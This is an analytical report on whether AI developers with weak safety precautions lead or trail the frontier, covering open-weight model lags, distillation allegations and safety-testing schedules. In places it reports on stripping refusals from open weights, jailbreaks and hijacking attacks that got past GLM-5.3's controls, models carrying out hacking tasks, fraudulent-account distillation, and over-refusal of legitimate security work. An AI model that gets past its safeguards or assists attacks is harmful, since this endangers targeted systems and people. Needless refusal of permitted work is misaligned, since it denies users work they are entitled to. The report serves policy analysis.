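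For Grok 4.6, xAI kept the same family of models and ran the extra training for longer. It used Grok 4.5 to write example answers, removed the faulty ones, and added practice tasks in programming, web design and engineering. A more cautious company could have taken the same steps.

Contrary Research argues that AI companies that own their data, hardware and products have a structural advantage, and xAI now owns all three. That advantage weakens the claim that less cautious developers lead in capability. xAI was leasing chips to Anthropic and Google while it trained Grok 4.5, so it could have run more safety tests by leasing out slightly less capacity, without taking any chips from Grok.

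## Open-weight developers with few safeguards

DeepSeek is one of several developers that release their models' weights and publish little about safety. None of them has taken a clear lead. Since 2024, the best open-weight models have mostly stayed two to seven months behind the best closed ones.

### Why released weights are hard to safeguard

The developer of a closed model can repair or withdraw it after launch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show how open-weight models differ. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, because those copies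 would still work even if OpenAI deleted its own.

The developer's filters also don't apply to downloaded copies, and users can train the refusals away. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove the safeguards. The best countermeasures withstand at most a couple of hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

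Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable precaution. Moonshot did this with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Casper and colleagues report that this works best when the developer removes a whole field of science. It may work less well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A developer can also keep the weights private if its tests go badly. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025 and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. No rule required such evaluations, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release weights.

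OpenAI also kept its best model closed. Two days after releasing the open-weight gpt-oss, it released GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Cautious companies tend to withhold the weights of their best models, so the strongest open-weight models come mainly from developers with weaker precautions. The lag between open and closed models is therefore a rough guide to how far those developers trail the frontier.

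### How far behind they are

On the Progress Index, Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in July 2024 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months from January 2026 onward. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

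Several evaluators have measured hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The latest estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers the newer GLM-5.3.

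| Measurer | What it tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days |
| Raschka | General ability | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days, 93 by December 3 |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
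| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Task length | Leading models, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
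| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's figures are low partly because most of them measure the lag on the day of release. The lag grows between releases, so an average that includes those weeks will be higher.

The lag is also longer on long tasks than on short ones. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same weakness that AISI did. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in a test of long attack chains.

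The hacking figures also come from either side of a jump in frontier models' hacking ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump, but it warns that open models may not match the jump as quickly. Barry found a longer lag for GLM-5.3, which may mean that open models have not matched it as quickly.

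A small change in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months, because the frontier rises in steps. In Epoch AI's spring data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, which put it eight months behind. By September, Epoch AI had raised GLM-5.1's score by one point, which moved it above every closed model released before Google's Gemini 3 Pro and cut its lag to less than five months. A difference of a month or two between two organizations' estimates therefore means little.

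The lag has no clear trend over the whole period. It shrank in hacking between 2025 and the summer of 2026, but on general ability Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind in 2026 as Llama 3.1 had been in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the lag has been about six months for several years. Open models look stronger in user votes. *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) found that they had drawn level with closed models on Arena several times since R1 but had never materially led.

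### Mistral, Meta and the Chinese developers

Mistral ranks last among the nine graded companies on both safety and capability. It released its first model in September 2023 with no moderation mechanism. That December, its Mixtral model roughly matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, released a year earlier. In June 2026, Mistral's best model scored 142.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed about a year and a half earlier. Mistral's lag has probably grown, even though it can buy advanced chips that American export controls keep from its Chinese competitors.

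Mistral makes safety tools for its customers. In July 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It helps businesses that want a filter, but it doesn't stop people planning attacks, because they won't install it.

Meta came closer to the frontier than any other open-weight developer when it released Llama 3.1 405B in the summer of 2024. The model's successor, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, and by November Meta was far behind. Meta released the weights of both generations, so openness can't explain why Llama 3.1 nearly caught up and Llama 4 fell behind.

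Meta then spent heavily on researchers and chips and recovered in 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model that it tested more thoroughly. The spending is a more likely cause of the recovery than the testing or the decision to keep the weights private. Meta has since released open weights again, but for a smaller model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, links to Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example of a model that can run on a personal device.

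The most capable open-weight models now come from China, where Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has made the steadiest progress. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, almost seven months after OpenAI's o3, which scored higher in Epoch AI's spring scores. Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which also scored higher. The next two Kimi models were even closer to the frontier on Raschka's index, though the two indexes aren't strictly comparable.

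Alibaba's progress was less even. Its open-weight Qwen3 model of July 2025 was only 100 days behind o3, but Qwen 3.5 Plus still hadn't reached o3's level in February 2026, ten months after o3's release. Alibaba recovered with larger models whose weights it kept private, and by June it ranked fourth among the graded companies.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, according to CAISI, but Kimi K3 passed it about a month later, in July. Z.ai regained first place among open models at hacking, where Kimi K3 was weak, with GLM-5.3. In the joint British and American test, K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on a target, in any of 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models did so in 20 on average with their safeguards off.

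### What GLM-5.2 refused

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework or results from any safeguard tests. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety policies, then gave the model hacking and biology tasks that could help someone do harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

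CAISI's results were more favorable. It sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model refused none of ten tasks that asked for working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker can easily leave out the purpose too, so refusals that depend on a stated purpose give little protection.

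GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. It was also harder to hijack than other open-weight models. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried made the model carry out an attacker's hidden instructions, although CAISI's automated attacks broke it sooner than they broke the closed American models. Some of this resistance must come from Z.ai's training, because CAISI ran a downloaded copy on its own servers, without any filters from Z.ai's service.

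Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues still got past the controls in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards on (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

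Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent researchers also got GLM-5.3 to do dangerous work. Epoch AI had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used them to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

American open-weight models can have the same weakness. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from a security firm, found that Nvidia's Nemotron, like the two Chinese models, withstood attacks less well than Claude Opus 4.8. One reason was that the open models show their full reasoning, which can contain harmful details even when the final answer doesn't.

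### Usage, price and revenue

Open-weight models have a large share of the usage that outsiders can see. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August 2026, seven of them built by Chinese companies. DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in number of requests for 51 weeks. In Mozilla's survey of software developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But developers got open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

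Low prices explain much of this popularity. On September 1, the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. AISI found larger cost differences when it compared models of similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

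Releasing a model's weights pushes its price down. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so a developer that charges much more than the cost of computing will lose customers to other hosts. This would also happen with a carefully tested model, which weakens the argument that poor safeguards make these models cheap.

The same competition makes it hard to earn money from them. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and had doubled every year since 2022. If it doubles again in 2026, it will be about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August. Investors are betting on much faster growth. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, over 600 times its 2025 revenue.

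In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will be the first to run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that the effects will start to show in their models three to nine months later. DeepSeek's latest funding round suggests that investors are still interested.

### Why people choose these models

Some people clearly choose open-weight models because they refuse less, which gives the market version of the claim limited support. The 7,000 altered models on Hugging Face exist because people wanted a model without refusals, but they make up less than half a percent of the more than two million models hosted there. OpenAI's gpt-oss had more safety testing than most open-weight models and gets 3 million downloads a month, so thorough testing doesn't put most users off.

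People who want an unrestricted model can download a carefully trained open-weight model and remove its refusals, or find a copy from which someone else has removed them. An open-weight developer therefore gains few extra users by skipping safety training.

Security work is the main exception, because many professionals need help with tasks that look like attacks. SaferAI's trouble with Claude Opus 4.7 would be a serious nuisance to a company whose business is testing networks. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In such an emergency, it helps if a model doesn't refuse hacking tasks and can run on the defender's own servers. Closed developers can serve some security customers by exempting trusted users from their filters.

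For most other customers, weak safeguards are probably irrelevant or a drawback. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, almost as many as named computing costs. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. The survey didn't separate the risk of misuse from worries about data, so it doesn't measure how much sales would gain from better safeguards.

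Download counts could better measure demand for weak safeguards. A model altered to remove refusals costs the same as the original and is just as open, so the share of users who choose the altered version measures that demand directly. It wouldn't count people who remove the refusals themselves.

### A steady lag

The best open-weight developers have stayed a few months behind the frontier for more than two years with few safeguards, which means they have improved about as fast as the leaders. This supports the no-penalty version of the claim. Lambert is surprised that the closed companies haven't pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power they have.

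The record is much less favorable to the capability version. Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all have an F for Risk Assessment, yet in June their best models spanned 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models. Differences in precautions can't explain a spread that wide among companies with the same grade. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of any open-weight model in Raschka's series, and its developer had taken the extra precaution of removing dangerous training data.

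Governments could still penalize open-weight developers. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Lambert thinks such bans can't work, because training a model close to the frontier is cheap enough that a developer in another country would soon release one. But a major attack using an open-weight model could quickly increase political support for restrictions.

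## Catching up with the leaders versus overtaking them

The best open-weight developers can keep up with companies that own far more chips partly because repeating a result costs less than discovering it. A fast follower reaches a level of capability soon after others have shown it to be possible, and more cheaply. A careless company could be a fast follower for years without ever leading, so its success in keeping up is weak evidence that carelessness would put it in front.

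### Why following is cheaper

A leader has to pay for the ideas that fail as well as the ones that work. If it tries ten ideas at $10 million each, finds one that works, and spends $100 million training a model with that idea, it spends $200 million in total. A follower that knows which idea worked can skip the other nine.

A follower can catch up without knowing exactly how the leader trained its model. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, but the model's release showed that long reasoning before an answer was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had R1 ready 130 days later. Published methods, such as the ones DeepSeek described for R1, leave followers with less to work out themselves. Experienced staff bring unpublished knowledge, such as which settings ruin a large training run. Meta spent heavily on hiring such people before it recovered with Muse Spark.

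Reaching the same result also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's estimate that a new design and better training recipes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. At that efficiency, a $100 million training run would cost $40 million. The follower in the example would then pay $50 million in total, a quarter of what the leader paid.

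A follower can make all of these savings and still test its models for months. It can also save money by training on a leader's outputs, which is the most disputed shortcut.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer usually works in four steps:

1. It writes a large number of requests in an area where the teacher is strong, such as programming.
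2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely.

For the last step, the developer measures the student's error on each answer:

loss = −Σ ln p(token | request and earlier tokens)

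Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher generated. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, but only 0.2 if training raises that to 80%. The teacher can also generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts.

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about developers that distill a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of service.

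### The allegations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

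Other accusations came before and after. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports a further accusation against Moonshot from the White House, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports another from OpenAI.

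| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Continuing efforts, with disguised methods |
| February 23 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February 23 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 23 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | The largest known campaign against Anthropic |
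| July | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Moonshot | Large-scale use of Claude Fable 5 |
| September 30 | OpenAI | Moonshot | Wide-scale distillation |

In written testimony to Congress, Yusuf Mahmood added that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

China rejected the claims about Moonshot and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and credited K3's own technical innovations.

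In February, Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Even if every number is right, distillation can explain only part of these models' strength. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to turn its base model into R1. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are more than four times that, enough to matter a great deal in post-training, but pretraining uses far more data. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its base model.

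This fits thezvi's view that K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pretraining, and that distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but was nowhere near the full explanation. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter Moonshot, also thought that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. The timing also weakens the White House accusation, because Claude Fable 5 had been public for at most 37 days when K3 launched, so its answers could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

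Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite American export controls. If so, better chips may explain some of K3's progress.

### What a student can and can't learn

Distillation transfers what appears in the teacher's answers, such as how it breaks up a problem or uses a tool. A student can surpass its teacher on tasks that a program can check. If the teacher solves 60% of a set of problems, the developer can train the student on only the correct answers, and the student can then improve further by training on its own attempts.

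But the student learns little about subjects its developer didn't ask about or the teacher refused to discuss. It also can't learn from a model that nobody outside the leading company can use. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that distillation has become harder now that models work as agents. Developers could once train on a teacher's whole answer, but much of the value now lies in the simulated workplaces where agents practice, which a company can easily keep private.

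Distilled models can look better in tests than in use. Kratsios warned in a memo that they may "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*.

Safeguards transfer poorly as well. A leader's filters are separate from the model, so distillation doesn't copy them, and a developer collecting useful answers will probably discard the refusals. Anthropic concludes that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The developer of a distilled model can still do its own safety training, and the computing for this was a very small part of the cost of R1.

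### Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking

Kimi K3 came within about five points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it was much further behind in hacking skills when UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined it in July 2026.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far the model gets toward a working attack. The other was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench averages.

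| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks in which the model ran its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The simulation had no defenders, so it was easier than attacking a well-protected company.

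K3's zero on ExploitBench is unlikely to be bad luck. A model that could run its own code on one target in ten would have only about a 1% chance of failing all 41 tasks, assuming the tasks are independent. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, and ordinary customers would get much less help from the American models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers could run only some of their usual tests on K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is less certain.

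The Decoder suggests that distillation caused the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming and very little about attacks. If this is right, a leader's caution can slow its followers in the skills the leader considers most dangerous.

K3 may instead have been worse at difficult reasoning in general than its benchmark scores suggested. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 was also far behind in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to filter. Some users quoted by thezvi wondered whether Moonshot had deliberately weakened K3's hacking skills. That seems less likely, because Moonshot would probably have advertised such a precaution, as it did when it took one three months later.

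K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides better evidence. Released in October, it is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it scored 95% on one Artificial Analysis hacking test, up from K3's 58%. Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily with post-training, and traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of Moonshot's internal attack tasks, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%.

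These results weaken the explanation based on Claude's refusals, since Moonshot could evidently build hacking skill through its own training. They don't rule it out, because K3 may have depended more on Claude than K3.1 Pro did, and the tests differ. Either way, the gap in hacking could close quickly. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model, though it still trails the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

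### Why a steady lag suggests following

Suppose the frontier rises by two points a month and a developer is four months, or eight points, behind. If the developer progressed independently at 1.5 points a month, it would be 20 points behind after two years. At 2.5 points a month, it would catch up in 16 months. The gap stays at eight points only if the developer progresses at the same rate as the frontier.

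Following the leader would explain why companies with very different budgets progress at the same speed, though independent companies could also do so by chance. Each new model from the leader shows the follower what to try next and, if the follower distills, gives it new answers to train on. In one small example, MiniMax switched to distilling a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up within four months and then have nobody to copy. It would have to pay for the nine ideas that fail as well as the one that works. If that halved its speed, it would be four points ahead after another four months. The old leader would have gained eight in that time. So if every leading company paused for long enough, they would eventually lose first place, but the new leader would probably advance more slowly than they had. In thezvi's view, China's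 developers would need a huge, expensive and lengthy transition to take the lead, even if American companies paused completely.

The steady lag doesn't prove that these developers depend on the leaders. Better chips and published research help both groups, which would also keep them progressing at similar rates.

### What would count as overtaking

A developer has overtaken the leaders if it is the first to reach a new level of general capability, or the first to use an important new method, and stays ahead over several releases. The lead should last at least until every major rival has released its next model. Otherwise, the result may depend on who released a model most recently. The lead should also appear on tests that the developer didn't choose.

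No developer with weak precautions has met this standard. These are the closest cases:

| Case | What it achieved | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Published a cheap method for training a reasoning model as good as o1 at mathematics | OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible |
| xAI, July 2025 | Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index for about four weeks | It never led the Epoch index, and xAI's next models fell behind |
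| Moonshot, July 2026 | Kimi K3 came first in a test of legal work by a wide margin | It led by only one point, 94.6% to 93.6%, when the test gave credit for partly correct work |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Kimi K3 used a new form of attention on a very large scale | It made training cheaper but didn't put K3 in front |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and led a programming test | It was fourth on the index, and Moonshot's own run of the programming test put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead |

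Moonshot's form of attention is the most likely to count as a new method. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Three quarters of K3's attention layers instead use a fixed-size memory that is updated with each token. An experimental Moonshot model from 2025 used up to 75% less memory this way. If the leading companies adopt the method, Moonshot will have been ahead of them on an important point.

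That lead would be hard to keep because Moonshot published a technical report along with K3's weights, which lets competitors copy the design. According to Interconnects, open models could win outright only if progress stalled or if their developers made a breakthrough and somehow kept it secret from the leading companies. A company that publishes its methods can't keep such a breakthrough secret.

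K3.1 Pro is the strongest case in the table, since GPT-6 Astra had shared first place on the index only a month earlier. But it is a poor example of carelessness, because Moonshot tried to limit its hacking skills.

### How a follower can put pressure on the leaders

A careless developer can affect safety even if it never leads the frontier. According to thezvi, R1's popularity forced other companies to show their models' reasoning and to release products sooner. OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1. That is too soon for OpenAI to have built the model in response, but it could have moved the launch forward.

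After K3's launch, some commentators called on American companies to remove the filters from their models. When users reported that K3 had completed a defensive security task that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused, the investor David Sacks argued that American models should do anything K3 would do. He has a point, because a refusal prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from a free model. thezvi agreed that companies should reduce mistaken refusals, but said it is hard to build a filter that blocks only the harmful requests no other model would fulfill.

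The call had no obvious effect on Anthropic. A month later, Claude's safeguards still withstood the simple attacks that defeated GLM-5.3. Competition has weakened the leading companies' pledges to pause, but those companies were also competing closely with one another, so followers are not solely responsible.

Distillation may push leaders to take some precautions. In response to the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its identity checks, improved its detection of coordinated accounts, and shared evidence with other companies. These measures can also help catch people who want to misuse a model. But if companies also hide their models' reasoning to prevent copying, outside researchers will have less to examine for signs of danger.

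A follower's dependence on the leader also limits how much pressure it can put on the leader. If a leader holds back a model for an extra month of tests, followers must wait another month to train on its answers. A leader with a four-month advantage would still have at least three months of it after the delay. Another leading company with a model almost ready is a more immediate threat, and the companies in that position are mostly the ones with the best safety grades.

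## How long safety testing delays a launch

The risk a leading developer takes by testing a model before release depends on how long the tests take and whether the launch has to wait for them.

A company has other work to do between training and launch, such as setting up servers and adapting its products. Suppose this takes four weeks. Three weeks of safety tests during the same period cost no time at all, while six weeks of tests delay the launch by two. In general:

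delay = testing time − time needed for the other launch work

The time between finishing a model and releasing it is an upper limit on the delay that safety testing causes, because testing causes no delay if it finishes before the other launch preparations.

### The known intervals

| Model | Period | Length | Did safety concerns hold back the launch? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
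| First Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | About 6 to 9 months | Yes, partly to avoid starting a race | Vague dates, from interviews with Anthropic's chief executive |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 to March 2023 | 218 days, including 6 months of safety and other work | Partly | Good, from OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | 1 week of tests | No | Good, from anonymous employees and an OpenAI representative |
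| OpenAI's models of early 2025 | Up to April 2025 | Days of tests | Apparently not | Fair, from eight anonymous people, without dates for each model |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | July to August 2025 | 18 to 22 days | Yes | Good, from public announcements |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 to April 7, 2026 | 42 days from internal use to release to partners | Yes, Anthropic withheld it from the public | Good, from Anthropic's system card |
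| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1, 2026 | 19 days | The US government interrupted access after launch | Good, from Anthropic's dated statements |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9, 2026 | 13 days | Yes, at the US government's request | Good, from public announcements |

### Claude and GPT-4 in 2022

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing the chatbot, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off a rush of investment. Claude came out in March 2023, according to NDTV.

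Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very commercially expensive". This is some of the best evidence for the market version of the claim, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first. But Amodei also wanted to avoid an arms race, so the length of the delay is weak evidence of how long the tests took. OpenAI, which benefited from the delay, wasn't careless either, since it was holding back a much stronger model, GPT-4, when it launched ChatGPT.

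OpenAI reported in GPT-4's system card that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated adjustments before the launch. This work also improved the product, as OpenAI's efforts to reduce made-up answers raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. Fortune (2023) describes the period as six months of fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety work is hard to separate from improvements in quality. A company with no interest in safety would probably have spent part of the six months the same way.

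OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI launched in March 2023. GPT-4 then led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for almost a year, so the longest lead followed one of the longest known delays. OpenAI could delay the launch without losing its lead because the delay was shorter than its lead over its rivals.

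### Shorter tests at OpenAI

By the spring of 2024, OpenAI was fitting its safety tests around the launch date. Its leaders had set a May launch for GPT-4o and invited employees to the launch party before testing began, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. Testers then squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. An employee said, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI representative said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted the schedule had been too tight.

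The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore probably not have delayed the launch, though the launched model would have been somewhat less capable.

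OpenAI gained little at the frontier by rushing the launch of GPT-4o. Its GPT-4 Turbo already led the ECI, and no competitor took first place until June 20, so OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for several more weeks without losing the lead.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, since GPT-4's six months included much more than tests.

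Five days after the report, OpenAI released o3 and took first place on the ECI from Google. If o3 was one of the models with only days of testing, the shorter schedule probably helped OpenAI's market position. Two more weeks of testing before the release would have extended Google's time in first place from 16 days to 30.

A short test can still be thorough if the developer uses more chips. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. With 10,000 such chips, that search would take about three days. But software can't replace every human tester, and someone still has to fix the problems it finds.

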